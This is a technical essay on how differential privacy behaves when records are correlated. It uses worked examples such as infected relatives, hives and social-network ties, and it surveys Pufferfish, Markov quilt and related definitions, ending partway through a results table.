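Ten relatives live at one address, and a contagious disease has infected either all of them or none. The local health office publishes the number infected there after adding Laplace noise with a scale of 2, which satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0.5. An attacker who considers both possibilities equally likely wants to know whether Mary, one of the ten, is infected.

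The true count is either 0 or 10. A published value of 10 or more is e^5 (about 148) times as likely if the relatives are infected as if they are healthy, so it raises the attacker's belief that Mary is infected from 50% to 99.3%. If the relatives are infected, the office publishes such a value half the time. Even a value of 8 gives odds of about 20 to 1 that they are infected, and an attacker who guesses "infected" whenever the value exceeds 5 is right 96% of the time.

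For a single record at ε = 0.5, a belief of 50% can rise to at most 62%. This limit applies when the attacker is choosing between two files that differ only in Mary's record, but the disease makes such a pair impossible here. The office has met the definition throughout, and group privacy still applies. For ten people, it allows exactly the factor of e^5 that the attacker obtains.

An attacker who already knew the other nine records would learn nothing from the count, because those records determine Mary's. The attacker who knows least beforehand learns most from it. Protection against an attacker who knows every record but one therefore does not imply protection against attackers who know less. Researchers often call the first kind of attacker a "strong adversary", a name that Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, consider misleading for this reason.

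### The no-free-lunch theorem

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala generalised this problem in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). They describe a game in which a data holder runs an algorithm on a dataset drawn from some probability distribution and publishes the output. An attacker who knows the distribution sees the output and must answer a sensitive question about the data. The question has k possible answers, all equally likely in advance, so without the output the attacker would have a 1 in k chance of being right.

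The theorem concerns algorithms whose outputs distinguish k datasets, one for each answer to the question. That is, there are k non-overlapping sets of outputs, and the output for each dataset falls in its own set with probability at least 1 − γ, for some small γ. For any such algorithm, there is a distribution under which the attacker wins the game with probability at least 1 − γ.

The proof uses a distribution that chooses each of the k datasets with probability 1/k. The attacker checks which set the output falls in and gives the answer for the corresponding dataset.

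Almost any useful algorithm meets the theorem's condition. One example is a noisy count of infected people in a file of 100, at ε = 0.5. If the question is whether Mary is infected, one of the two datasets can consist of 100 infected people and the other of 100 healthy ones. An observer would mistake one dataset for the other only if the noise exceeded 50, which happens less than once in 100 billion runs. The data holder could make the datasets hard to tell apart by choosing an ε not much larger than 1/100, but the count would then be useless.

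Dwork and Naor had already proved that no useful release can meet Dalenius's aim, but their attacker needs specially constructed side information. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's attacker needs only to know how the data arose. Their theorem shows that any promise to limit what attackers infer from a useful release must rest on assumptions that rule out some distributions of the data. The distribution in their proof is as contrived as Dwork and Naor's side information, since it allows only k datasets and ties everyone's records together, so the theorem does not show that real data expose people in this way. Kifer and Machanavajjhala use two more realistic examples to show where assumptions about the distribution enter.

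### Published totals and friendships that one person causes

In the first example, the data holder has already published some exact figures from a table. Suppose a hospital sorts its patients into 100 groups and publishes the exact total for groups 1 and 2 together, for groups 2 and 3 together, and so on up to groups 99 and 100. These 99 totals do not determine the 100 individual counts. The hospital then publishes a count for every group at ε = 1, adding noise of scale 1 to each.

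An attacker can estimate the size of group 1 in a hundred ways. One estimate is the noisy count for group 1. Others are the first total minus the noisy count for group 2, and the first total minus the second total plus the noisy count for group 3. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 in each estimate but only 0.14 in their average. Rounding the average gives the exact size of group 1 more than 99.9% of the time, and the attacker can then find the other 99 counts by subtraction.

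The published totals link the groups' counts, much as the disease links the relatives' records. If group 1 had one more patient, group 2 would need one fewer to keep the first total correct, group 3 would need one more, and so on through the table. Any two different tables that fit the totals therefore differ in all 100 groups, and the noisy counts can be up to e^100 times as likely under one table as under the other. *Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* explains that critics use cases like this to challenge the claim that the guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows.

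Much of the harm, though, comes from the exact totals, which were not differentially private. If the hospital had left Mary out of the noisy counts, one of the attacker's hundred estimates would have shifted by 1 and their average by 0.01, so the attacker would still have recovered the table.

In the second example, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends. If the network later deletes Bob's account and his friendships from its data, the friendship between Alice and Charlie remains. Kifer and Machanavajjhala argue that privacy for Bob means hiding the evidence that he took part, including friendships he caused between other people.

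Suppose Bob makes 20 friends on a social network, and his introductions lead to 30 more friendships among other members. The network publishes its total number of friendships, with ε = 0.1 for a change of one friendship. For Bob's own 20 friendships together, ε is 2, so removing them could change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 7. But if Bob had never joined, the total would be lower by 50. For 50 friendships ε is 5, which allows a factor of about 148.

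Applying this idea requires knowing how many friendships Bob caused, which the network's data do not show. Kifer and Machanavajjhala used statistical models of networks to estimate the influence of a single link, and they concede that evidence of participation is hard to define in general. Their rule of thumb is that one record contains all the evidence of a person's participation only if the records are independent.

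### What the guarantee implies for independent records

A theorem in Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou's *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008) supports this rule of thumb. It shows that if records are independent, there is no need to assume that the attacker knows all the other records. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (Hehir, Niu and Slavković, 2025) restates the theorem for independent records that may come from different distributions. The attacker knows these distributions and uses the output to test whether Mary's record has one value or another. If neighbouring datasets differ in the value of one record, the usual limit holds, so the test's power is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate.

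*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) states the same fact in terms of beliefs. It defines an inferential privacy parameter, ν, such that no output can multiply the attacker's odds between two possible values of Mary's record by more than e^ν. When records are independent, ν is at most ε.

The probability of an output given that Mary is infected is an average over all the records that the other people might have, weighted by how likely those records are if she is infected. The probability given that she is healthy is a similar average. If the records are independent, the other people's records are equally likely in both cases, so the two averages use the same weights. For each possible set of other records, the definition limits the ratio of the two probabilities to e^ε, so the ratio of the averages cannot exceed e^ε either. Among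 the ten relatives, the weights differ because all the weight falls on nine infected relatives if Mary is infected and on nine healthy ones if she is healthy.

The theorem is consistent with the smoking study, which changed an insurer's beliefs about a smoker who did not take part. The theorem's attacker knows the distributions and so already knows how often smokers get cancer. An insurer who does not know this has to treat smokers' records as related, because each case of cancer in a smoker makes the next seem more likely. Independence is therefore a condition on what the attacker knows as well as on the people in the data. This condition is hard to meet when a study aims to discover something new about a population.

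### How far correlation weakens the bound

Ghosh and Kleinberg studied the cases between full independence and complete dependence. When records are fully independent, ν is at most ε. If Mary has a twin whose record always matches hers, ν can reach 2ε. If a dataset contains n people whose records always match, ν can reach nε, as in the case of the relatives.

Their first main theorem gives the exact worst case for yes-or-no records that are *positively affiliated*. Roughly, one person's "yes" never makes another's less likely, whatever answers the remaining people give. For such records, no algorithm with a given ε reveals more about Mary than the ordinary noisy count does, which is one of the most common methods in the field. A regulator who works out the bound for the noisy count therefore has a bound for every other algorithm with the same ε.

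The theorem makes it possible to calculate what happens if the disease spreads less reliably. Suppose that Mary is equally likely to be infected or healthy, and that each of her nine relatives has the same status as Mary with probability p, independently of the others once hers is fixed. The formula then becomes

ν = ε + 9 ln[(p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)) / ((1 − p) + p·e^(−ε))].

The first term comes from Mary's own record and the second from her relatives' records. At p = 50%, a relative's status is unrelated to Mary's, so the second term is zero. The table gives the results for ε = 0.5.

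| Chance that a relative's status matches Mary's | ν | A belief of 50% about Mary can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 62% |
| 60% | 1.4 | 80% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 91% |
| 80% | 3.2 | 96% |
| 90% | 4.1 | 98.3% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 99.3% |

Weak correlations matter if there are enough of them. A relative's status that matches Mary's 60% of the time predicts her health poorly, but nine such relatives nearly triple ν. With more such relatives, ν would grow in proportion to their number.

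The same mathematics applies to repeated records of one person. Ghosh and Kleinberg credit Kobbi Nissim with observing that their model can describe several databases to which the same people contribute. If a phone reports a habit every day, and differential privacy protects each day of use with ε = 0.5, ten days of the same habit are equivalent to ten identical relatives.

Checking pairs of people for correlation is not enough to establish that a dataset is safe, because every pair of records can be independent while larger groups are related, as in an example by Ghosh and Kleinberg. Suppose nine groups of three people each contain an odd number of infected people if Mary is infected and an even number if she is not. Any one other person's status reveals nothing about Mary's. An ordinary noisy count of all infected people at ε = 0.5 reveals little, with ν at about 0.76. But an algorithm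 could count the groups with an odd number of infected people, add 1 if Mary is infected, and add noise at the same ε. One record can still change this count by only 1, but Mary's status changes it from 0 to 10, so ν is 5. Such a count would have to be chosen deliberately, but it shows why the theorem requires positive affiliation and not merely positive correlation between pairs.

### When many weak links stay harmless

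In a large population, everyone is linked to many others, at least remotely. Ghosh and Kleinberg examined whether these links inevitably destroy the guarantee, using the example of a dataset containing Zeus and all his descendants. Each person has a yes-or-no trait, and each child's value matches the parent's with probability p > 1/2.

If each person has three children, the number of Zeus's descendants triples with each generation, but their correlation with his trait is multiplied by 2p − 1. At p = 0.6, each generation therefore contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times as much evidence as the one before. The contributions add up to at most 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... = 2.5, so for small ε, ν is at most about 2.5ε, however many generations there are. At p = 0.7, each generation contributes 1.2 times as much as the one before, and the sum grows without limit.

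With three children per person, the threshold is p = 2/3. Below it, a regulator can limit inference as much as desired by choosing a small enough ε. Above it, no single ε can push ν below a certain positive level for families of every size, though a smaller ε still helps for a family of fixed size. Ghosh and Kleinberg derived this result from the physics of magnets, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours. If this influence is strong enough, a weak external field can magnetise the whole material, and a differentially private output affects an attacker's beliefs in the same way.

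The analogy also implies that ν can jump as ε changes. For some patterns of correlation, ν is 0.2 at ε = 0.19 but 20 at ε = 0.2. An attacker's odds can change by a factor of 1.2 when ν is 0.2, and by a factor of nearly 500 million when ν is 20. Ghosh and Kleinberg proved that such patterns exist, but not that they are common in real data. Still, a regulator who knows only that records are correlated cannot assume that a small change in ε has a small effect.

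A second main theorem covers weak dependence of any kind, including negative correlations and records with more than two possible values. It uses the influence of one person's record on another's, which is how much changing the first can alter the probabilities for the second when everyone else's records stay fixed. The influence is half the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which any such probability can change. If the influences on each person add up to at most 1 − δ, then ν is at most 2ε/δ. This δ is unrelated to the slack in the relaxed definition. If the total influence on each person is at most one half, a regulator who wants ν to be at most 1 can require ε = 0.25.

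This bound is safe but can be loose. If two people's records match 60% of the time, each has an influence of about 0.2 on the other, and the theorem limits ν to 2.5ε, whereas the exact figure at ε = 0.5 is 1.2ε. If they match more than 88% of the time, the influence exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no limit, although ν cannot exceed 2ε for two people. To use either theorem on a social network, a data holder would also need to find out from another source how strongly its users' records depend on one another, given whatever else an attacker may know.

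### Two readings of one definition

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. Kifer and Machanavajjhala set out to correct what they saw as popular misconceptions, including the claim that differential privacy needs no assumptions about the data. In a 2012 follow-up, they called assumption-free definitions of privacy a myth. Changchang Liu and colleagues went further in 2016, writing that existing methods' guarantees hold only for independent records. *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a blog post about that work from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes an attack that used friendships to infer people's locations from differentially private answers.

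Frank McSherry, another of the definition's original authors, rejected the claim about independence in a series of blog posts in 2016. The definition includes no distribution of records, so independence cannot be one of its assumptions. As Hehir and colleagues recount, he distinguished between *your secrets*, which others can learn only if you share information about them, and *secrets about you*, which may include anything sensitive about you. Differential privacy protects the first kind but gives no general guarantee for the second. McSherry also questioned whether people have a right to stop others from drawing conclusions about them from other people's data, since such a right would block much of science. He challenged his critics to explain why that right should count as privacy.

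Tschantz and colleagues traced the disagreement to the difference between correlation and causation. Someone who looks in the health office's file and sees that Mary's record reads "infected" can conclude that the other nine records do too, and that the published count will probably be near 10. If someone instead edits Mary's record to read "infected" and leaves the rest of the file alone, the count rises by 1. Critics of differential privacy are asking about the first case, in which Mary's record is evidence about the others, while the definition limits the effect of changing a record, as in the second case.

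In the notation of causal inference, do(D = d) means setting Mary's record D to the value d by intervention, instead of observing that it has this value. Tschantz and colleagues proved that an algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy if and only if

Pr[output | do(D = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output | do(D = d′)]

for every person's record, every pair of values d and d′, every output and every distribution of the data. The ε is the same as in the original definition, and the result needs no assumption about independence or about what the attacker knows. If one replaces the intervention with an observation, the condition becomes strictly stronger than differential privacy. The two conditions coincide if the records are independent, or if the attacker knows all the other records.

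The causal reading applies to a person's record, not to the fact it describes. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of Ada and her son Byron, who both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. If Ada had been born with a different gene, Byron might have had a different gene too, and both records would have changed. Ada's gene can therefore affect the output by up to 2ε, while her record can affect it by at most ε. If Mary brought the infection home, her illness accounts for all ten cases in the count, but her record adds only one.

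*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), by Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith, compares what an attacker believes after a release that used a person's data with what the same attacker would believe after a release that did not. It shows that differential privacy keeps these two beliefs close, however the records are related, although both may be far from what the attacker believed before the release.

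### Testing both readings on the relatives and on a friendship

Both sides can be right in the example of the relatives. Suppose Mary refuses to give the health office her data, and the other nine take part. The true count is now either 0 or 9, so the evidence can shift the odds by a factor of up to e^4.5, or about 90. The attacker's belief that Mary is infected can rise from 50% to 98.9%, compared with 99.3% if she takes part. Her own decision makes little difference, which is the guarantee under the causal reading. But the attacker can still learn from the release, with near certainty, whether she is ill, which is what the critics object to.

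Only the family as a whole can prevent this. If all ten refuse, the office publishes pure noise and the attacker's belief stays at 50%. Tschantz and colleagues therefore see a use for both the causal reading, which helps a person decide whether to take part, and the inferential one, which matters for the participants collectively. Their example is a model that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Even if its developers trained it with differential privacy, anyone could use it on a person who had never contributed a photograph. Someone worried about such a model would gain little by staying out of the study alone, and would have to persuade others to stay out too.

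The mathematics supports McSherry and Tschantz and colleagues on the narrow question of what the definition assumes, but it supports the critics on what organisations may tell the public. If an office told Mary that nobody could learn much about her health from its count, it would be wrong. Choosing a smaller ε would help only if the office allowed for the size of her family. To keep the attacker's belief at or below 62%, it would need ε = 0.05 and noise of scale 20, which would make a count of ten people useless.

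Both readings are harder to apply to a friendship. Hehir and colleagues point out that a relationship is a secret about both people in it, but that it is unclear whose secret it is. In a medical survey, the two neighbouring datasets correspond to Mary's choice to give or withhold her data, but two networks that differ in one friendship may not correspond to anyone's choice. If Alice hides her friendship with Charlie, he may still list it, and their messages or mutual friends may reveal it. An algorithm can strictly limit the effect of that one entry in the data without giving either of them control over whether others learn of the friendship.

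The inferential reading is at least clear about the question, which is whether an attacker can tell that Alice and Charlie are friends. Many papers on social networks have claimed that edge privacy, which takes one relationship as its unit, prevents this. Hehir and colleagues give the counterexample of an insect hive with two queens, where every other pair is more likely to cooperate if the queens do. Suppose there are 20 insects, and every other pair has a 60% chance of cooperating if the queens cooperate and a 40% chance if they do not. The expected number of cooperating pairs is then about 114 if the queens cooperate and 76 if they do not. More than 99% of the time, a noisy count at ε = 0.5 would reveal whether the queens cooperate, although their own relationship adds only 1 to the count.

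Insects with two queens are an extreme case, but Bob's introductions have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that a network's operator could decide explicitly which effects to limit. The guarantee could cover only the direct effect of Bob's joining, which is to add his own account and friendships, or also the indirect effect on friendships between other people. Covering the indirect effect would require a model of how friendships form. Since any such model may be wrong, they suggest requiring the guarantee to hold under several models, or deliberately overestimating Bob's influence.

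## Privacy definitions for social graphs and dependent records

### One tie or one person

Before the operator of a social network can offer differential privacy, it must decide what counts as one change to its data. Michael Hay and colleagues described the two usual choices in 2009, treating the network as a graph with people as nodes and the ties between them as edges. Neighbouring graphs differ in one tie under edge privacy, and in one person and all of that person's ties under node privacy.

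*Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026) points out that node privacy implies edge privacy but not the reverse, because one person may have many ties. *N2E* (2025) defines node privacy by deleting a person, so removing a single tie takes two steps, deleting one of the two people and then adding them back without the tie. Node privacy at ε under this definition therefore gives edge privacy at 2ε. If we start instead from edge privacy at ε = 0.5, group privacy gives someone with 200 ties a guarantee of only ε = 100, which is no real protection.

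Node privacy also fits the causal reading better. Hehir and colleagues observe that its neighbouring graphs can correspond to one person agreeing or refusing to share their data. Edge privacy has no such natural interpretation, and it does not protect other data the network stores about its members, such as their age or employer. In the local model, it is also unclear who should report a tie. If Alice's and Charlie's phones each report their friendship with separate noise at ε, the combined guarantee for the friendship is only 2ε.

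The drawback of node privacy is the amount of noise it requires. The table gives sensitivities for a network of up to 1,000 people. A triangle is a set of three people who all know one another, and sociologists count triangles to measure how tightly knit a network is.

| Statistic | Edge privacy | Node privacy | Node privacy if nobody has more than 50 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ties | 1 | 999 | 50 |
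| Number of triangles | 998 | 498,501 | 1,225 |

Adding or removing one tie changes the number of ties by 1, but it changes the number of triangles by the number of friends its two people have in common, which could be everyone else. In *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis*, Jiang, Pei and colleagues (2021) call the sensitivity of a triangle count unbounded because it grows with the graph. In a network of 1,000 people, one person can know all 999 others and, if they all know each other, belong to 498,501 triangles, which is the sensitivity under node privacy. If nobody in the network has more than 50 ties, there are at most about 408,000 triangles, so noise scaled to 498,501 would hide the count completely at ε = 1.

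The degree sequence, which lists how many ties each person has, lies between these extremes. Adding or removing one tie changes two people's entries by 1 each, so the sensitivity under edge privacy is 2. For a small example graph, *Private Graph Data Release* (2021) gives a sensitivity of 2 under edge privacy and 6 under node privacy. Removing a person with three ties has an effect of 6 because it deletes that person's entry of 3 and lowers three other entries by 1 each.

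### Capping the number of ties

In real networks, hardly anyone knows everyone else. Node-private algorithms therefore usually trim the graph so that nobody has more than a chosen number of ties, D. Among graphs that meet this limit, adding or removing one person changes the total number of ties by at most D.

Deleting people who have too many ties can itself break the privacy guarantee. Suppose the operator deletes everyone with more than 50 ties, and 1,000 people have exactly 50. If a newcomer befriends all 1,000, each of them exceeds the cap and is deleted, so one person has changed the total number of ties by tens of thousands.

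Shiva Kasiviswanathan and colleagues published a safer method for counting ties in 2013. In effect, the operator gives each tie a weight between 0 and 1, making the total weight as large as possible while keeping the weights of each person's ties to a sum of at most D. If nobody has more than D ties, every tie gets a weight of 1 and the total is the exact count. Adding a person cannot lower the total, because the old weights are still allowed if the new ties get a weight of 0. It cannot raise the total by more than D, because the new person's ties can add at most D. The sensitivity is therefore D for every graph, including those in which some people have more than D ties.

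A cap distorts the count when a few people have a large share of the ties. Consider a network in which 99,000 people have 20 ties each and 1,000 people have 1,000 each, all of them to people in the larger group. The network has 1.49 million ties. With a cap of 100, the method returns 590,000, about 60% too low, although the noise at ε = 1 has a scale of only 100. A cap of 1,000 causes no distortion, and the noise scale is still less than 0.1% of the total. The higher cap is better here, but the operator cannot set the cap to the largest number of ties any person has without using some of the privacy budget to find that number.

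For some questions, no moderate cap on each person's ties works. An epidemiologist may want to know how many people have hundreds of contacts, because those people can spread a disease widely. A sociologist may want to know how unequally friendships are distributed. A moderate cap removes so many ties from highly connected people that they look much like everyone else.

### When edge privacy hides a single tie

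Edge privacy needs far less noise but may hide little, as the earlier example of the hive with two queens showed. Hehir and colleagues state that example for a hive of any size, in which ordinary pairs cooperate with probability a if the queens cooperate and with a lower probability b if they do not. An attacker can guess whether the queens cooperate by checking whether the noisy share of cooperating pairs exceeds (a + b)/2. The probability that this guess is right approaches 1 as the hive grows, whatever the value of ε.

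The attack works because the noise keeps the same scale while the number of informative pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of insects. A hive of 1,000 insects has 499,500 pairs. Even if the queens' cooperation raises the other pairs' chance of cooperating only from 49.9% to 50.1%, the attacker is right about 92% of the time at ε = 0.5.

As with Mary's relatives, the algorithm still meets the definition. It hides the difference between two hives that are identical except for the queens' relationship, but anyone who knows how hives work would find only one of those hives plausible.

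Hehir and colleagues prove that if ties form independently, an output released under edge privacy can change an attacker's odds that a particular tie exists by at most a factor of e^ε. They also give a weaker bound for limited dependence. If the presence of one tie can change the probability of any pattern in the rest of the graph by at most a factor of e^α, the attacker's odds can change by at most a factor of e^(ε+α).

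Suppose that a friendship between two colleagues raises the chance of each of five other friendships from 40% to 60% and does not affect any other ties. Then α is 5 ln 1.5, or about 2.0. At ε = 0.5, the limit is e^2.5, and a belief of 50% that the two colleagues are friends could rise to about 93%. Reducing ε never brings the limit below e^2.0. Group privacy for the six related ties gives a much lower limit of e^0.6 at ε = 0.1, but the operator would need to know which ties are related.

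Statisticians often describe networks with exponential random graph models, in which features such as mutual friends make a tie more or less likely. Hehir and colleagues show how to calculate a bound on α from such a model. If each additional mutual friend raises the odds of a friendship, the bound can grow with the number of friends two people might share, so it may guarantee almost nothing in a large network.

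### Friend recommendations from private ties

Social networks also use private ties to suggest new friends. In *Personalized Social Recommendations* (2011), Ashwin Machanavajjhala, Aleksandra Korolova and Atish Das Sarma proved a limit on how accurate such suggestions can be under edge privacy.

Suppose an algorithm makes one recommendation to Alice from a network of a million people, aiming to choose whoever has the most friends in common with her. The best candidate shares four friends with her, and almost everyone else shares none. Some stranger must therefore have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being recommended. Adding ties between this stranger and five of Alice's friends would make the stranger the best candidate. If the algorithm is ε-differentially private with respect to single ties, these five changes can multiply the stranger's chance by at most e^(5ε), which is about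 148 at ε = 1. In the changed network, the algorithm would therefore recommend the best candidate at most about 0.015% of the time.

The algorithm needs an ε of at least ln(500,000)/5, or about 2.6, to recommend the best candidate at least half the time in every such network. This minimum is lower for well-connected people. If Alice's best candidate shared 49 friends with her, a stranger would need 50 new ties to overtake that candidate, and the minimum ε would be about 0.26.

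The three researchers also tested private algorithms on a network of votes among Wikipedia users and on a sample of Twitter connections. They concluded that good private recommendations were possible only for a small share of users, or with a large ε, which gives weaker privacy. It is hardest to make good private recommendations for users with few connections, who need them most.

### Pufferfish

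Edge and node privacy change the unit of privacy but still limit only the effect of changing that unit. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem, also developed a definition that limits inference directly. Under *Pufferfish*, the data holder has to specify three things: the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions that might have produced the data. An algorithm M satisfies it if, for every such pair s and s′, every distribution θ in the set under which both are possible, and every output w,

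Pr[M(X) = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) = w | s′, θ].

The probabilities now depend on the data X as well as on the algorithm's random choices. For the relatives at one address, s could be "Mary is infected" and s′ "Mary is healthy". For an attacker whose beliefs match one of the distributions, no output could then change the odds between these two statements by more than a factor of e^ε.

The strength of a Pufferfish guarantee depends largely on the set of distributions it covers. If the set consists of every distribution with independent records, and the secrets are the values of individual records, Pufferfish is equivalent to differential privacy. If the set consists of all distributions, no useful release is possible.

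Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, gave the first method that works for any such choice. They illustrate it with a contagious disease in a group of four people. The number infected is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 10%, 15%, 50%, 15% and 10%. Learning whether Alice is infected changes these probabilities:

| Number infected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
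|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Alice is healthy | 20% | 22.5% | 50% | 7.5% | 0% |
| If Alice is infected | 0% | 7.5% | 50% | 22.5% | 20% |

The method measures how far probability has to move to turn one row into the other. The second row has only 7.5% at 1, so some of the 20% at zero has to move to 2. No probability needs to move further than two places, so the data holder adds Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε. Group privacy would require a scale of 4/ε, because all four records could change together. The usual noise for a count has a scale of 1/ε and would reveal too much about Alice. Song and colleagues call this method the Wasserstein mechanism, after the distance measure it uses, and prove that it never needs more noise than group privacy.

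For Mary and her relatives, the reduction in noise depends on how the disease spreads. If it infects either all ten people or none, the count is 10 or 0 and the method needs as much noise as group privacy. But suppose each of the nine relatives has a 60% probability of sharing Mary's status, independently of the others. Then no probability has to move more than three places. To limit the change in the odds about Mary to a factor of e^0.5, the health office needs noise with a scale of 6, compared with 20 under group privacy. A scale of 5.6 would be enough according to Ghosh and Kleinberg's exact formula.

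The promise fails if the office is wrong about how often relatives match Mary. With a scale of 6, a 50% belief that she is infected should rise to no more than 62%. It can rise to 68% if relatives match her 70% of the time, and to 84% if they always match her. The office could allow for the 70% case by including both 60% and 70% in its set of distributions. It would then need a scale of 10, which is still only half the noise of group privacy.

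Song and colleagues prove a general limit on how much a wrong assumption can weaken the guarantee. Suppose that, given each secret, the attacker's probability for every possible dataset is within a factor of e^Δ of the probability under one of the assumed distributions. Then the guarantee weakens from ε to at most ε + 2Δ. This limit is useful for small datasets, but Δ refers to the probability of the entire dataset, so errors about individual records can accumulate. If the probabilities of 100 independent records are each wrong by 5% in the same direction, Δ can reach about 4.9, which raises the limit by nearly 10.

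Calculating the noise can also be difficult because, as *Attribute Privacy* (2020) notes, finding the distance for every pair of secrets is typically infeasible. *Noise Reduction for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) found that a related Wasserstein method adds more noise than necessary.

### Dependent and Bayesian differential privacy

Two other definitions require different information about the data. Changchang Liu and colleagues, whose attack used friendships to infer locations, proposed *dependent differential privacy* in 2016. The data holder specifies L, the largest number of records that depend on one another. Without further information, this amounts to group privacy for L records. The data holder can reduce the noise by also giving each pair of related records a coefficient between 0 and 1 for the strength of their relationship. If Mary's nine relatives each had a coefficient of 0.2, a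 count would need noise for 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 records instead of 10.

This is much simpler than listing probability distributions, but the data holder needs a way to obtain the coefficients. Song and colleagues criticise an earlier method of this kind for not explaining how to calculate its measure of correlation from a set of possible distributions. If the coefficients are too low, the mechanism adds too little noise. Pairwise coefficients may also miss dependence that appears only in larger groups, as in Ghosh and Kleinberg's example of odd and even numbers of infections.

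Bin Yang and colleagues introduced *Bayesian differential privacy* in 2015. The data holder specifies a single probability distribution for the data, and the privacy guarantee must hold however many of the other records an attacker already knows, from none to all, and whichever ones they are. For the ten relatives, the most dangerous attacker knows no other records, and noise with a scale of 5.6 is enough.

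In other cases, an attacker who knows part of the data is more dangerous. In Ghosh and Kleinberg's odd-and-even example, an ordinary noisy count at ε = 0.5 reveals little about Mary to someone who knows nothing else (ν = 0.76). But if an attacker knows that two of the three people in each of the nine groups are healthy, the third is infected exactly when Mary is. The count is then either 0 or 10, and ν rises to 5. Protecting Mary only from the attacker who knows nothing else would therefore leave her exposed to the one who does.

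Yang and colleagues worked out noise levels for data that follow a Gaussian Markov random field, a type of bell-shaped distribution. Because the definition relies on one distribution, it does not allow for uncertainty about how strongly records depend on one another. A data holder who overestimates the correlation adds unnecessary noise, and one who underestimates it promises more privacy than the noise provides.

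### Chains of behaviour

Repeated records of one person often have a simpler structure. What someone is doing now depends strongly on what they were doing ten minutes ago, but much less on what they were doing last week. Song and colleagues' *Markov quilt mechanism* uses this to reduce the noise.

Suppose a phone records every ten minutes whether its owner is at home, and an app publishes the total for a week. The secret is whether the owner was at home at one particular time. The simplest model of such data is a Markov chain, in which the next record depends only on the current one. In this example, each record has a 90% chance of being the same as the one before it.

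The mechanism picks one record before the secret and one after it, which together form the quilt. In a Markov chain, an attacker who knows these two records learns nothing more about the secret from records further away. The records between the two may all depend on the secret, so the mechanism treats them as a group. The quilt records also reveal something about the secret, so the mechanism subtracts this amount, e, from the privacy budget, ε. If there are N records between the quilt records, a count needs noise with a scale of N/(ε − e).

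A wider quilt covers more records, but the records at its ends reveal less about the secret. With ε = 1, the best quilt here has its ends two hours before and after the secret. There are 23 records between them and e is about 0.28, so the noise scale is 23/(1 − 0.28), or about 32. Group privacy for the whole week would need a scale of 1,008, the total number of records. If the app protected only single records, it would use a scale of 1, which would do little to hide a visit of several hours.

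The advantage depends on how quickly the owner's behaviour changes. If the owner had a 99% probability of staying in the same state, the scale would be about 365 for a week of data. For a single day, the mechanism would do no better than group privacy, which needs a scale of 144. The mechanism's noise stops growing with the length of the data only once the data cover a much longer period than the owner's behaviour takes to change.

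The data holder needs to specify which records depend directly on which others, and a range of possible probabilities. Finding a good quilt can take a great deal of computation for more complicated networks of dependence. A simple chain may be a poor model even for one person. Someone who visits a clinic every Tuesday creates records a week apart that predict each other, whatever happened in between. The quilt does not account for this habit because it relies on the intervening records to block the connection.

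### Why repeated releases lead back to differential privacy

Pufferfish's privacy guarantee can also fail when an algorithm runs more than once on the same data. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. An algorithm publishes two complete datasets side by side, one real and the other a decoy drawn at random from the assumed distribution. It always puts the dataset in which Mary is infected on the left and the one in which she is healthy on the right. Someone who sees this output once learns nothing about which dataset is real, so the algorithm satisfies Pufferfish with ε = 0. But if it runs again with a new decoy, anyone who compares the two outputs can identify the real dataset, because it is the one that hasn't changed.

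Nobody would use this algorithm, but it shows that two releases with no measured privacy loss can together expose everything. Protecting more secrets does not necessarily help. In another example by Bai and colleagues, every bit of the data is treated as a secret, and an attacker can still reconstruct the whole dataset after an average of three runs.

They then asked what would prevent this. For privacy losses to add up as they do under differential privacy, and for further processing not to weaken the guarantee, the algorithms must satisfy inequalities of the same kind as those that define differential privacy. Data holders who want to limit inference over repeated releases therefore still need differentially private algorithms.

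Bai and colleagues also give a rule for converting one guarantee into the other. Consider the b records that depend most strongly on a secret. Let a(b) be the most that all the remaining records could reveal about it, measured on the same scale as ε. A differentially private algorithm with ε for each record then satisfies Pufferfish with

b·ε + a(b).

The first term is group privacy for the closest records, and the second is a penalty for weaker links to everyone else. The data holder can choose the b that gives the lowest total. Dependent differential privacy without coefficients corresponds to setting a(b) to zero once b reaches L, and the Markov quilt to setting b to the number of records inside the quilt.

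The penalty applies only once, however many releases there are. In the phone example, ten counts that each satisfy Pufferfish with a limit of 1 have a combined limit of about 7.5 instead of 10. The formula also shows how much a wrong assumption weakens the guarantee. If the app assumed a 90% chance of staying in the same state and the true figure was 99%, noise with a scale of 32 would guarantee a limit of about 4.3 instead of 1, and the odds could change by a factor of more than 70 instead of 2.7.

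Bai and colleagues tested their approach on check-ins from Foursquare, a location-sharing app, by trying to find the three most visited types of place in each of 77 countries. They fitted a Markov chain to 400 days of data and used the next 100 days for testing. They used the exponential mechanism, a standard differentially private method that selects popular options with higher probability, instead of adding noise to every count. The table shows how often each method correctly identified the most popular type of place.

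| Pufferfish ε | New method | Markov quilt | New method, allowing for 20% error | Markov quilt, allowing for 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 36% | 42% | 16% |
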